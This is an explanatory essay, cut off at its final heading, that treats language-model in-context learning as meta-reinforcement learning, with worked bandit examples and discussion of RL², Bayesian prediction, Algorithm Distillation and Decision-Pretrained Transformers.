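# In-context learning and multi-round dialogue as meta-reinforcement learning in language models

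## What do in-context learning, reinforcement learning and meta-learning mean?

In-context learning is a change in a language model's behaviour caused by the text it is reading, while the model itself stays the same. Suppose a model gets a logic puzzle partly right, and a grading program replies with a score of 4 out of 10. The model tries again with its first attempt and the score in view, and gets a 7. A few attempts later, it solves the puzzle. The model itself has not changed, so a new conversation about the same puzzle would start again at around 4.

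The model may have learned from the low score to avoid the moves it had just tried. Or the second attempt may have gone better simply because the model had a first draft to build on, in which case a score of 9, or no score at all, would have worked just as well. One interpretation of such cases is that training has produced a second, faster learner inside the model, which learns from rewards much as a reinforcement learning algorithm does. This interpretation comes from meta-reinforcement learning, a field older than today's large language models, and stating it precisely requires some of that field's vocabulary.

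A language model is a neural network whose weights, often billions of numbers set by training, determine how it turns an input into an output. When people use the finished model, the weights normally stay fixed and only the input varies. The context window is the text the model can read at once, including earlier attempts, feedback and its own replies. In *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) give the standard example of a prompt that pairs "hello" with "bonjour" and "thank you" with "merci", then gives "goodbye" alone, and the model supplies the French. They argue for a much wider definition that includes any use of earlier material in a sequence to improve later predictions or decisions, provided the ability came from training on many sequences. Following an instruction and working out what a pronoun refers to both qualify. By that standard,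 the puzzle-solver learns in context if its earlier attempts help at all, though whether it is doing reinforcement learning is a narrower question.

### Rewards, policies and the two-armed bandit

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from reward, a number that measures how good an action or an attempt was. The learner is not shown the right answer. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and learning means finding a policy that collects more reward. An episode is one complete attempt at a task.

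The simplest interesting problem of this sort is the two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two levers. Each lever pays 1 with some fixed probability and otherwise 0, and the player knows neither probability. Say the left lever pays 70% of the time, the right pays 40%, and the player has 100 pulls, each of which is a short episode. Someone who knew the rates would pull left every time and expect to earn 70, while someone pulling at random would expect 55. A learner's earnings depend on how fast it finds the better lever and how much reward it gives up in the process. Exploration means choosing a lever for what the pull will reveal rather than for its expected immediate reward.

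A second difficulty, which bandits don't have, is credit assignment, which means working out which of several earlier actions caused a reward. A lever's pay-out always comes from the pull just made, but the puzzle's score of 4 out of 10 arrives after dozens of steps and doesn't show which of them went wrong.

A neural network usually learns a policy through weight-based reinforcement learning, which changes its weights to make rewarded actions more likely. This is slow. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) noted in *RL²* that the best systems of the time needed tens of thousands of episodes for each Atari game, or nearly 40 days of continuous play, while the human player in the comparison needed two hours.

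A player's behaviour can also change with experience while its rule stays fixed. Suppose a player uses the same formula before every pull, computing (wins + 1) / (pulls + 2) for each lever from the record so far, and pulls the lever with the higher value. Both levers start at 1/2. The player tries left and loses, so left drops to 1/3. It then tries right and wins, so right rises to 2/3 and the player pulls it again. A loss on that pull lowers right to 1/2.

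In symbols, let the history before pull t be hₜ = (a₁, r₁, …, aₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁), the list of past actions and their rewards. The player then draws its next action from

aₜ ~ π(action | hₜ).

In a task such as a maze, the history also contains what the player has seen. An ordinary policy looks only at the current situation. In a bandit that is always the same two levers, so with fixed weights the policy would pull left at the same rate forever. A history-dependent policy can change that rate as the history grows. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) defines a reinforcement learning algorithm as a function that maps data to a policy. π(action | history) fits this definition because a history of ten pulls gives a rule for choosing the eleventh, and a longer history gives a different rule. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues,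 2025) explains the equivalence more simply, noting that a reinforcement learning algorithm and a history-dependent policy both take in the complete history and output an action. A system with frozen weights can therefore still learn, because the history, or whatever memory of it the system keeps, changes.

A history-dependent policy can still be a poor learner. The counting rule, for example, never explores. If the 70% lever fails on its first pull and the 40% lever wins, the worse lever's estimate will settle near 0.4 while the better lever's stays at 1/3, and the rule may never try the better lever again. Statisticians have designed better rules by hand. Thompson sampling draws a plausible pay-out rate for each lever, given the record, and pulls the lever with the highest draw. UCB1 adds a bonus to each lever's average, with larger bonuses for levers tried less often. Gittins indices give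 the optimal play when the pulls never end and later rewards count for less. The goal of meta-reinforcement learning is to produce a rule of this quality through training instead of designing it by hand.

### Two loops

Meta-learning is learning how to learn. It needs a family of related tasks and has two loops. The slow outer loop sets the weights over many tasks, and the fast inner loop adapts to one task while the weights stay fixed. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) gives the example of a racing game in which the track is more slippery on some days than on others. How to steer and when to brake are the same everywhere, so the outer loop can learn them once. The driver then has to find out how slippery the track is that day in as few races as possible. In a bandit problem, the outer loop covers thousands of slot machines, each with its own pay-out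 rates, and the inner loop is a series of pulls on one of them. Lampinen and colleagues describe language models in the same way, with a single document as the inner loop.

Some meta-learning methods change weights in the inner loop. In the best known, Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, the outer loop finds starting weights from which the network can learn each new task in a few ordinary training steps. Language models are compared with the other branch of meta-learning, which Hoppmann and Scholz call memory-based. In this branch, the inner loop takes place entirely in the network's activations, the temporary values it computes while processing its input, and clearing them erases whatever the network has learned there.

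### The networks of 2016

Two groups published nearly the same memory-based design in November 2016. Duan and colleagues at Berkeley and OpenAI wrote *RL²: Fast Reinforcement Learning via Slow Reinforcement Learning*, and Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues at DeepMind wrote *Learning to reinforcement learn*. Both used a recurrent network, which reads its input one step at a time and carries a memory, a list of numbers, from each step to the next.

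1. Draw a new slot machine with random pay-out rates and clear the network's memory.
2. Give the network its previous action and the reward that followed.
3. The network updates its memory, mₜ = f(mₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁; θ), where θ stands for the weights, and draws its next action from π(action | mₜ; θ).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the run of pulls on this machine is over, without clearing the memory.
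5. Use an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to adjust θ so that the total reward over whole runs goes up. Return to step 1.

After training, step 5 stops and θ stays fixed. Because mₜ depends on everything that has happened since it was last cleared, step 3 is a compressed form of a history-dependent policy.

For tasks longer than a single pull, Duan and colleagues also gave the network the current state and a flag marking the end of each episode. The memory survives from one episode to the next and goes blank only when the task changes. (The two papers' vocabularies clash: a "trial" is the whole run on one task for Duan and colleagues and a single pull for Wang and colleagues, who call the whole run an "episode".)

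Step 5 counts the reward of the whole run, r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N, averaged over many tasks. A pull that gives up a little reward but reveals the better lever can therefore raise the total by improving later pulls. If the outer loop scored each pull only by its own pay-out, that pull would count as a loss. Scoring the whole run means the outer loop can favour weights that explore, even though nobody programs the exploration in.

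Duan and colleagues tested the trained network on bandit problems of several sizes, using 1,000 new problems for each size, with pay-out rates drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They tuned the hand-made rules separately for each size and gave Thompson sampling and the Gittins method the true distribution of pay-out rates. The "greedy" column shows results for the counting rule described above. Each cell gives the average total reward.

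| Levers, pulls | Random | Greedy | Thompson sampling | UCB1 | Gittins | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 levers, 10 pulls | 5.0 | 6.6 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 5 levers, 100 pulls | 49.9 | 74.8 | 74.7 | 78.0 | 78.3 | 78.7 |
| 10 levers, 100 pulls | 49.9 | 77.1 | 76.7 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 levers, 500 pulls | 249.6 | 402.8 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

On short runs, the network matches rules that specialists took decades to develop, though most of those rules are designed to perform well in the very long run and can be improved on somewhat early on. On the largest problem, it performs well below the Gittins strategy. To find out why, Duan and colleagues trained the same architecture to imitate recorded Gittins play, and it reached the Gittins level. The network could therefore implement the better algorithm, but the outer loop had failed to find it.

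They also trained a network to find a target in small mazes, shown as images, with two attempts at each maze. On mazes that were not in its training, its successful first attempts averaged 52.4 steps and its second attempts 39.1, because it could head for a target it had found before. Occasionally it failed to retain the target's location and searched the maze again. Third, fourth and fifth attempts, which went beyond the two used in training, were slightly worse than the second, at 42.6 to 43.9 steps.

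Wang and colleagues trained a network of 48 memory units on 20,000 two-armed bandits with 100 pulls each, then set the learning rate to zero and tested it on 300 new ones. The network did better than Thompson sampling and UCB but worse than Gittins, though these results are averages over the best five of 100 training configurations. When they removed only the reward from the network's input, it performed at chance. This settles the earlier question about the puzzle for these networks. It is an easy case, however, because a player can't learn which lever is better from a list of past pulls without pay-outs, whereas rereading a failed attempt at a puzzle can help even when nobody has scored it.

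Another of their tasks isolates exploration. Among eleven levers, one pays 5 and nine pay 1. The eleventh pays between 0.1 and 1, and the exact amount identifies the lever that pays 5. The player has five pulls. On the first pull, the informative lever pays 0.55 on average and any other lever pays 1.4. The trained network pulled the informative lever first and then the lever that pays 5 on the other four pulls, for a total of about 20.5. A player who searched the other ten levers at random and kept pulling the lever that pays 5 after finding it would average 11. Thompson sampling and UCB cannot use the information from the eleventh lever, because they treat each lever as a separate problem.

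The learning procedure a network acquires can also differ from the one used to train it. When Wang and colleagues varied reward rates slowly in some episodes and quickly in others, the network's choices fitted a learner that gave more weight to recent results in the fast-changing episodes. The network could infer which kind of episode it was in only from its own rewards. In a visual task modelled on Harry Harlow's experiments with monkeys in the 1940s, the network saw two unfamiliar pictures, one of which was always rewarded. It guessed on the first choice, then picked the rewarded picture every time. Even with the best settings and the better of two architectures, only 43% of training runs reached that level.

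It is less clear how far this learning extends beyond the training tasks. Wang and colleagues trained some networks on machines whose two pay-out rates always summed to 1, so that a loss on one lever raised the expected pay-out rate of the other. These networks did better than networks trained on independent levers whenever the new machines shared that pattern, and worse when the new levers were independent. Beck and colleagues say more generally that training of this kind on a narrow family of tasks may not carry over to tasks outside it. Moeini and colleagues report a hypothesis that early systems generalised so little because the network identifies which training task the new one most resembles and then acts as if it were in that task. In a bandit this is hard to tell apart from learning, since a player that knows which machine it is facing has nothing left to learn. The two can be distinguished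 only on a task unlike any in training, where there is no similar task to recognise but a general learning procedure should still make progress.

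## Why would training produce a model that learns inside its context window?

OpenAI trained GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, to predict the next piece of text. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, described the result as meta-learning. In their description, the outer loop is pretraining, the long first phase in which the model reads a huge body of text and picks up a broad range of skills. The inner loop takes place while the finished model reads a single prompt, and "in-context learning" was their name for that inner loop. (The labels have since drifted. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still treats in-context learning as a form of meta-learning, but makes the pretrained model the inner loop and has the examples in the prompt guide the outer one.)

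The inner loop improved GPT-3's scores on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions. The model answered 64.3% of questions correctly from an instruction alone, 68.0% after one worked example, and 71.2% with as many examples as its context window could hold. Across many tasks, larger models tended to gain more from examples than smaller ones. This is not reinforcement learning, because the examples came with the right answers and the model received no score for its own attempts. Brown and colleagues left open, in a footnote, whether the model was learning new tasks or recognising patterns it had met in training, and they used "meta-learning" to cover both.

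Getting from GPT-3 to a reinforcement learner takes a longer argument.

1. The text in a language model's training contains a great many tasks.
2. To predict that text well, a model has to work out from the context which task it is facing.
3. Training therefore favours weights that make the model adapt to its context.
4. A dialogue with feedback puts attempts and their rewards into the context.
5. So the model's adaptation in such a dialogue amounts to reinforcement learning.

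The steps about prediction hold up fairly well. The jump from prediction to reward is harder to justify.

### Tasks in ordinary text

Few web pages consist of worked examples followed by a question, but most contain smaller tasks that require using earlier text. Lampinen and colleagues use the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", in which "it" refers to the trophy. Replacing "big" with "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase. The sentence introduces two objects and a relation between them, and the reader has to apply that relation a few words later. A model has to do something similar on a larger scale when a prompt contains examples.

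They also propose a general test, which compares the best possible predictor that sees only the current item and its position in the sequence with the best possible predictor that also sees everything before it. If the second predicts better, training on such sequences will produce some kind of in-context learning. Ordinary text passes this test easily, but so do very simple tasks. In one of their examples, a network only has to store an item and repeat it after a delay. This counts as in-context learning because the network can do it with items that were not in its training data.

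Nobody has to divide the text into tasks, either. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019), a DeepMind report on memory-based meta-learning, shows how one unbroken stream of data can serve as many tasks. A network with a finite number of memory states must keep returning to at least one of them. The process producing the data may be in a different state at each return, so the stretches between returns work like separate tasks, each with its own hidden setting. An outer loop that adjusts the weights on a long enough window of past data therefore does meta-learning, though its designers can't easily control what the network learns to learn.

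### Averaging over the possible tasks

The claim that good prediction requires working out the task has a precise form. Write x₁ … xₜ₋₁ for the context and xₜ for the next token, the word or piece of a word that comes next. The best prediction is

P(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) = Σ P(task | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) × P(xₜ | task, x₁ … xₜ₋₁),

where the sum runs over all possible tasks. In words, the predictor asks what would come next under each task and averages the answers, giving more weight to tasks that fit the context better.

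Suppose every document records the tosses of a single coin. Half the documents use a coin that lands heads 80% of the time, and the other half use one that lands heads 20% of the time. Before the first toss, the best prediction for heads is 0.5. After one head, the probability that this is the 80% coin rises to 0.8, so the prediction becomes 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. After a second head, the probability of the 80% coin is 0.94 and the prediction is about 0.76. The same formula gives every prediction, so the predictions change only because the context has grown.

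Ortega and colleagues explain why training pushes a network towards this formula. Each round of training draws a task and generates a sequence from it, without showing the network which task was drawn. The network's loss at each step is −log of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Averaged over many tasks, the total loss is smallest when the probability the network gives each continuation matches how often that continuation follows the context. By Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, that frequency equals the right-hand side of the formula. The network only has to fit the data, so it doesn't need a list of tasks or an explicit calculation of their probabilities.

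Ortega and colleagues tested this on coins with random biases, using a small recurrent network and sequences of ten tosses. If every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the best prediction for the probability of heads is (heads + 1) / (tosses + 2), the same formula the counting player used for each lever of the slot machine. Only the two counts matter, so heads-then-tails should leave a predictor in the same state as tails-then-heads. The ideal predictor's states form a regular grid, and when they plotted the trained network's memory, it closely resembled that grid.

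The formula also limits the extra loss from not knowing the task. Over a sequence of any length, the averaging predictor's total loss exceeds that of a predictor told the task in advance by at most −log P(task), where P(task) is the task's share of the training data. This limit is about 10 bits for a task that makes up one in a thousand training sequences. There is no limit for a task with a share of zero, because no amount of context can raise its probability above zero. On this account, a model that seems to learn a new task is finding the right task, or mixture of tasks, among those that training has made available.

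*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) applied the same formula to language models. Its example prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then breaks off after "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability. In the paper's explanation, biographies often move from a name to a nationality to an occupation, and a model that predicts biographies well has to infer this pattern, which the paper calls a concept. The prompt is unusual because real biographies don't jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues prove that a predictor that fits its training data exactly can still reach the lowest possible error as the number of examples grows, provided that each example carries more information about the concept than the odd jumps between examples take away.

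They then built an artificial language with five concepts, each with its own probabilities for what follows what, and trained small networks on 1,000 documents. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt. When they trained on a single concept, extra examples no longer helped. Training on random sequences containing every possible transition didn't work either, which suggests that adaptation came from the mixture of concepts and not from varied data as such. The networks also failed on prompts built from concepts outside the training data, so their in-context learning consisted of choosing among concepts from their training data.

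### How closely do trained models follow the formula?

The argument that training produces adaptation because adapting would help depends on training finding the best predictor. Ortega and colleagues assume that it does, and call this a very strong assumption. The assumption failed for the recurrent network that fell short of the Gittins strategy on 50 levers. But in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) found that their trained networks behaved like the ideal Bayesian solution on a number of prediction and bandit tasks. The networks' internal states could also approximately simulate those of the Bayesian solution, and vice versa.

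Training on prediction may favour adaptation, but two networks can predict their training text about equally well and differ a good deal in how they use a prompt. In one comparison, Xie and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer and a recurrent network. A transformer, the design behind GPT-3, can look back at every earlier token in its context window, while a recurrent network carries a compressed memory forward. The two ended training with almost the same loss on new documents, 1.33 for the transformer and 1.35 for the recurrent network. With 64 examples in the prompt, however, the transformer was right 81% of the time and the recurrent network 96%.

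For large language models, the evidence on the Bayesian account is mixed. *Meta-in-context learning in large language models* (2023) gave GPT-3 a series of number-prediction tasks in a single context window. GPT-3 improved both within each task and from one task to the next, and within tasks it matched or slightly beat a standard Bayesian method. Its starting assumptions apparently moved towards the true statistics of the tasks, as the formula would predict. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, describes work in which transformers imitated a Bayesian predictor even on kinds of function they had not been trained on. That result is more hopeful than the one from Xie and colleagues, whose models failed on new concepts.

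By contrast, *AutoElicit* (2024) reports a study from the same year which found that language models violate the martingale property. A Bayesian predictor has this property because the average of its possible next predictions, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is, equals its current prediction. In the coin example, the prediction before any toss is 0.5. It becomes 0.68 after a head and 0.32 after a tail, and since both are equally likely, the average is still 0.5. If the average moved away from 0.5, the prediction would be shifting without evidence. The study concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. This is evidence against the formula as an exact description, but a model can adapt to its context, and benefit from doing so, without following Bayes' rule.

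### From prediction to reward

A dialogue with feedback has the elements of a reinforcement learning problem, with the model's replies as actions, the scores as rewards, and the history stored in the context window. The formula π(action | history) therefore applies to both the puzzle-solver and the bandit player.

The two differ in what the outer loop rewarded. Duan and colleagues adjusted their network to collect more reward, so it had to use a record of losses to make better choices. Pretraining adjusts a language model to predict text, and a score of 4 out of 10 is just more text. The score may be evidence that the writer is a weak student, in which case the most accurate prediction for the next attempt is another poor one. A model may be able to identify the answers that would score well and still not write them. Training on prediction therefore need not produce a model that acts on its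 rewards, but two experiments with artificial data show that it can.

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, trained a transformer to imitate reinforcement learning agents as they learned.

1. Run an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on many separate tasks, starting afresh on each.
2. Save every action, observation and reward from each run, including the clumsy early attempts.
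3. Train a transformer to predict each action from the history before it. The loss is −Σ log π(aₜ | hₜ; θ), summed over all steps and tasks, where θ again stands for the weights.
4. Freeze the weights and give the transformer a new task and an empty context. It acts, and its actions and their rewards go into the context.

The learners in the data gradually improve, so to predict the next action after seeing several episodes, a transformer must predict slightly better behaviour than it has just read. When it chooses its own actions, the episodes in its context are its own, and the same prediction leads it to improve on them. This happens even though the training objective in step 3 doesn't include getting a high reward.

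In one experiment, the transformer learned to imitate UCB on bandits with ten levers, where the odd-numbered levers were better 95% of the time. In testing, the even-numbered levers were better 95% of the time. The transformer and networks trained by Duan and colleagues' method both learned well on bandits like those in training, but the transformer handled the reversal better. In another task, an agent had to find a goal in a dark 9 × 9 room, where it knew its own position but could locate the goal only by receiving a reward there. Laskin and colleagues report that the transformer learned in context in several such environments and needed less data than the algorithm it had imitated.

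Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, trained their Decision-Pretrained Transformer to name the best action for a task from a record of past actions and rewards, rather than to imitate a learner. They knew the best action because they had designed the task. The loss is −Σⱼ log π(a* | s, Dⱼ; θ), where a* is the best action, s is the current situation, and Dⱼ is the first j entries of the record. For bandits, they used five levers with average rewards between 0 and 1, added noise to each reward, and gave the transformer records of up to 500 pulls.

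At test time the record starts empty, and the transformer samples each action from the probabilities it predicts. This makes it explore, even though it was never trained to. Suppose that, given the record, the right-hand lever has a 30% chance of being the better of two. A well-trained transformer gives that lever a probability of 0.3, so it pulls it 30% of the time. As evidence comes in, the probability moves towards 0 or 1 and the transformer gradually stops exploring. Choosing each lever with the probability that it is the best one is Thompson sampling, and Lee and colleagues prove that the transformer is equivalent to it under certain conditions. In their experiments, the transformer explored about as well as hand-designed algorithms. When it chose from a fixed record, it matched Thompson sampling and did much better than choosing the lever with the highest average.

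The transformer could also find structure that the algorithm producing its training records had not used. In some bandits, the payouts of different levers follow a shared linear rule, so pulling one lever gives information about the others. Lee and colleagues collected records with an algorithm that ignored this rule, but the trained transformer explored about as efficiently as an algorithm designed to use it.

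A model trained to predict the best action picks an action only if it might be the best one, so it never deliberately gives up reward for information. Ortega and colleagues had already noted this limitation in Thompson sampling. In the eleven-lever problem, where one low-paying lever reveals which lever pays 5, the informative lever is never the best one, so a transformer trained to name the best lever would learn to avoid it. By contrast, the network that Wang and colleagues trained on total reward pulled it first. Training on prediction can produce a model that learns from reward, but how the model explores depends on what it learned to predict.

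### Does web text resemble this training data?

Both experiments used data made for the purpose. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) gives a general description of such data, in which an algorithm collects the record and the transformer learns to predict an expert's actions. Lee and colleagues' method is a special case. On the web, human writers fill both roles, rarely in an orderly way.

Earlier transformers had learned from recorded behaviour without becoming able to improve by trial and error. Laskin and colleagues hypothesised that either the recordings contained no learning or the context was too short to include any. They also trained a transformer on records of expert play alone, and it did poorly on the bandits compared with the one trained on learning histories.

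Much of the web is closer to expert play, because a published proof or a working program leaves out the failed attempts that came before it. Other pages, such as help forum threads, include the failures. Someone describes a fault, tries a suggested fix, reports that it didn't work and tries another. Like the learning histories in Algorithm Distillation, such a thread records attempts and outcomes in order, followed by a change of course. If it ends with the correct fix, it also resembles one of Lee and colleagues' examples, because the right action follows a record of what people tried.

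The resemblance is loose because outcomes appear in words more often than in numbers, and many threads end without a solution. The person who finally posts the fix may also have recognised the fault at once, without using the failed attempts above it. A model can learn from such a thread that failures tend to precede solutions without learning how to use the failures to find one. Web text plausibly teaches a model some ability to learn from outcomes, but neither experiment shows how much. Later training, in which developers reward a model's own attempts, could add more.

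### Is this only conditioning on observations?

Critics of DeepMind's work on meta-reinforcement learning argued that its networks were just conditioning on their observations, an objection that applies equally to language models. Any network that plays a bandit well must base its choices on past rewards, much as a network that plays the video game Pong bases its choices on where the ball is. Nobody says that a second learning algorithm has emerged inside the Pong network. On this view, calling the bandit network's behavior emergent learning makes a predictable result sound like a discovery.

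The critics are right that the result is predictable, because successful training will produce a history-dependent policy whenever the best policy for the task depends on the history. But such a policy can itself be a reinforcement learning algorithm, so a model can learn by conditioning on its history. In the coin example, the predictor learns about the coin by conditioning on the tosses.

The comparison with Pong also leaves out a difference in what the player can observe. The screen shows the ball's position, but the record doesn't show which lever is better, so the player has to estimate this from many noisy pay-outs, update the estimate, and discard it when a new machine arrives. There is no sharp line between the two cases, but "learning" is a reasonable word for the second. The word is also useful because the inner procedure can differ from the one that trained the weights, as it did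 in Wang and colleagues' networks. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) lists the learning rate, the update method and the biases as possible differences. Researchers can measure these, and saying that "the network conditions on its observations" doesn't predict any of them.

The objection is stronger against claims about what happens inside the network. One network might keep an estimate for each lever, another might compare the record with machines from its training, and a third might search through possible plans. All three could pull the same levers. If every good policy would behave the same way, we can't tell from the behaviour which mechanism produced it. This is why Mikulik and colleagues had to compare internal states as well as choices, a comparison that is much harder in a large language model.

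### When a model treats its own actions as evidence

A model that learns from other people's behaviour can go wrong when it starts to act for itself, because it may treat its own guesses as evidence. In most training text, the people who act know things that the text doesn't state, so a reader can learn from their actions. For example, if an experienced player pulls the left lever on a two-lever slot machine, the left lever is probably the better one. But when the model pulls the left lever, it may be guessing, and seeing that guess in its context window shouldn't change its estimate of which lever is better.

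Take a machine with one good lever, which pays 70% of the time, and one bad lever, which pays 40%. Either lever is equally likely to be the good one. The training text records experts who know the machine and pull the good lever 90% of the time. The model now plays a new machine, happens to pull left, and loses. A loss has a probability of 0.3 if left is good and 0.6 if left is bad, so the chance that left is good should fall from 1/2 to

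0.3 / (0.3 + 0.6) = 0.33.

If the model treats its own pull as an expert's, it counts the pull as evidence too:

(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 0.82.

The model has become more confident in the lever it just lost on. After a second loss on the left, the correct probability is 0.20 and the mistaken one is 0.95. The model will keep pulling left, and each loss will make it more confident. It is using the reward in its context window, but the reward can't outweigh the false evidence from the model's own choices.

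Something similar could happen in a dialogue. Writers who state an answer usually have some grounds for it, so a model that guesses an answer and then reads it back may treat the guess as evidence that the answer is right, and defend it when the user objects.

Ortega and colleagues' mathematical remedy is to treat past actions as interventions. The learner updates its beliefs based on what happened after each action, but not on the fact that it chose the action. To train a network to do this, they let it choose the actions during training and use an expert only to calculate the loss. Because the network's own actions carry no hidden knowledge, it learns not to infer any from them. Lee and colleagues' bandit records avoid this problem for a similar reason, since the researchers chose how often to pull each lever without regard to its pay-out. In Algorithm Distillation, the imitated learner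 starts each task knowing nothing about it, so over a full history its actions reflect only what it has experienced.

Web text doesn't provide this protection, so the problem is a real reason to doubt that feedback in the context window will affect a model with only pretraining as it affects a reinforcement learner. Training on the model's own attempts should reduce the problem, because the actions in the context then come from the model rather than from better-informed people. Researchers can test for the problem by checking whether a model becomes more likely to repeat an action after choosing it, even when the action fails.

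### Three claims about learning from feedback

The claim that a language model does reinforcement learning in its context window can mean any of three things, each stronger than the last.

1. **The model improves with feedback.** The puzzle-solver's later attempts score higher than its first. Training on varied text gives good reason to expect this, because feedback carries information about the task and a good predictor uses such information. But the score itself may contribute nothing.

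2. **The model improves because of the reward.** If someone replaced the 4 out of 10 with a 9 and left everything else in the context unchanged, the next attempts would be different, and over many puzzles they would be worse. Algorithm Distillation and the Decision-Pretrained Transformer show that training on prediction can produce learners of this kind from suitable data. They don't show that pretraining on web text does.

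3. **The model runs an identifiable reinforcement learning procedure.** The model might keep an estimate for each action and adjust it after each reward, or choose each action with the probability that it is the best. To support this claim, researchers have to specify the procedure precisely enough to predict the model's choices on unfamiliar tasks, including its mistakes, and show that other procedures predict them less well. On easy tasks this is difficult, because many procedures soon settle on the same action.

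## How does adapting in context differ from reinforcement learning in the weights?

Learning procedures that end up choosing the same action can respond very differently to the first piece of evidence. For example, three learners face a new slot machine with two levers, A and B, and each starts out choosing A half the time. Each pulls A once and wins 1. One learner then chooses A 51.25% of the time, another 66.7%, and the third 90%.

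### One win on lever A

The learner at 51.25% changes its weights. It has only two of them, a preference a for lever A and a preference b for lever B, and it turns them into a probability with the softmax formula:

π(A) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ).

Both preferences start at 0, which gives 50%. After the win, the learner takes a policy-gradient step, the basic operation of weight-based reinforcement learning. It compares the reward with a baseline, here 0.5. Because the reward was higher, it raises the preference for the lever it pulled and lowers the other. With a learning rate of 0.1, the changes are

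a: + 0.1 × (1 − 0.5) × (1 − π(A)) = + 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = + 0.025

b: − 0.1 × (1 − 0.5) × π(B) = − 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = − 0.025

and the new probability of choosing A is e^0.025 / (e^0.025 + e^−0.025) = 0.5125.

The learner that chooses A with probability 66.7% keeps its weights fixed and records its pulls. It uses Thompson sampling, which means it chooses A with the probability that A is the better lever. Before any pulls, it assumes that every pay-out rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If A pays at rate p, then B is worse with probability p, because B's rate is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The probability that A is better therefore equals A's expected rate. After one win in one pull, the counting formula gives an expected rate of (1 + 1) / (1 + 2) = 2/3.

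The learner at 90% also uses Thompson sampling, but it uses the fact that one lever on every machine pays 90% of the time and the other pays 10% of the time. A win on lever A is nine times as likely if A is the good lever, so the chance that A is good becomes 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9.

The learner that changes its weights would need 17 wins in a row on A to reach 66.7%, and about 100 to reach 90%. A higher learning rate would speed this up. One win would be enough to reach 66.7% at a rate of 1.4, or 90% at a rate of 4.4. But the learner can't tell from one pull which rate suits the machine. The right rate depends on how much the levers on such machines usually differ, which a learner can find out only from other machines.

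In meta-reinforcement learning, this knowledge comes from extensive training in the outer loop. Wang and colleagues gave their network two million practice pulls before testing it on new machines. An untrained network with the same win in its input would favour A only by chance. Updating weights can also be a fast way to learn if an outer loop has prepared them, as in Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning. In both cases, the inner loop is fast because of what the outer loop has already learned about the tasks.

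That knowledge can be wrong for a particular machine. If the levers pay out 55% and 45% of the time, then after one win on A, the probability that A is the better lever is only 0.55. The learner that expects 90% and 10% still puts it at 0.90, while the small policy-gradient step ends up closest to 0.55.

### Memory, data and cost

In a language model, a change to the weights can affect every conversation, whereas the context window affects only the one in progress.

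| | Adapting in context | Weight-based reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The text in the window and the activations computed from it | The weights |
| How long it lasts | Until the text leaves the window | Until later training overwrites it |
| Data needed | Sometimes a single attempt | Usually many attempts |
| Capacity | The length of the window, and how well the model uses it | Billions of weights, which also hold everything else the model knows |
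| Cost per use | The model has to process the extra text each time | No extra text, but developers pay for the training first |
| Dependence on prior knowledge | High: the outer loop must have taught the model how to use such a record | Lower: slow progress is possible from almost nothing, if some attempts earn reward |
| Failed attempts | They stay readable, so the model can diagnose them or repeat them | They make their own actions less likely, and then the text is gone |

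Weight-based reinforcement learning needs many attempts partly because each one supplies little information. If the only reward is a pass or a fail, an attempt can supply at most one bit. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made this complaint about language models in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), estimating that an episode of tens of thousands of tokens yields about one bit. Hard tasks yield even less, averaging about 0.08 bits per attempt when one attempt in a hundred succeeds.

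Feedback in the context window can be much richer than a numerical reward, because a tester can write down which step failed and why. But developers can also train weights on written feedback, so part of this difference comes from the type of feedback rather than from whether the model adapts in context or in its weights.

The difference is clearer when every attempt fails. Suppose a model makes four attempts at a puzzle, all of them score 0, and the baseline is their average score. Reward minus baseline is then 0 for every attempt, so the policy-gradient step doesn't change the weights. A model with the same four attempts in its context window could at least rule out four answers, though language models may not do this well.

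Whether adapting in context or changing the weights takes less computing power depends on how many people share what the model has learned. If 1,000 conversations each need the same 10,000-token record, their contexts hold 10 million extra tokens in total, whereas one change to the weights would serve all of them. For a single user, adapting in context can be more efficient, because computers run a model efficiently only when many requests use the same weights at once. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (2026), Patel roughly estimates that a model such as DeepSeek V3 needs more than 2,400 simultaneous requests. An individual with a private copy of the weights might use computing power 100 times less efficiently. This estimate assumes that personal learning changes all the weights. A small add-on to shared weights would avoid much of this inefficiency.

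### Which generalises better?

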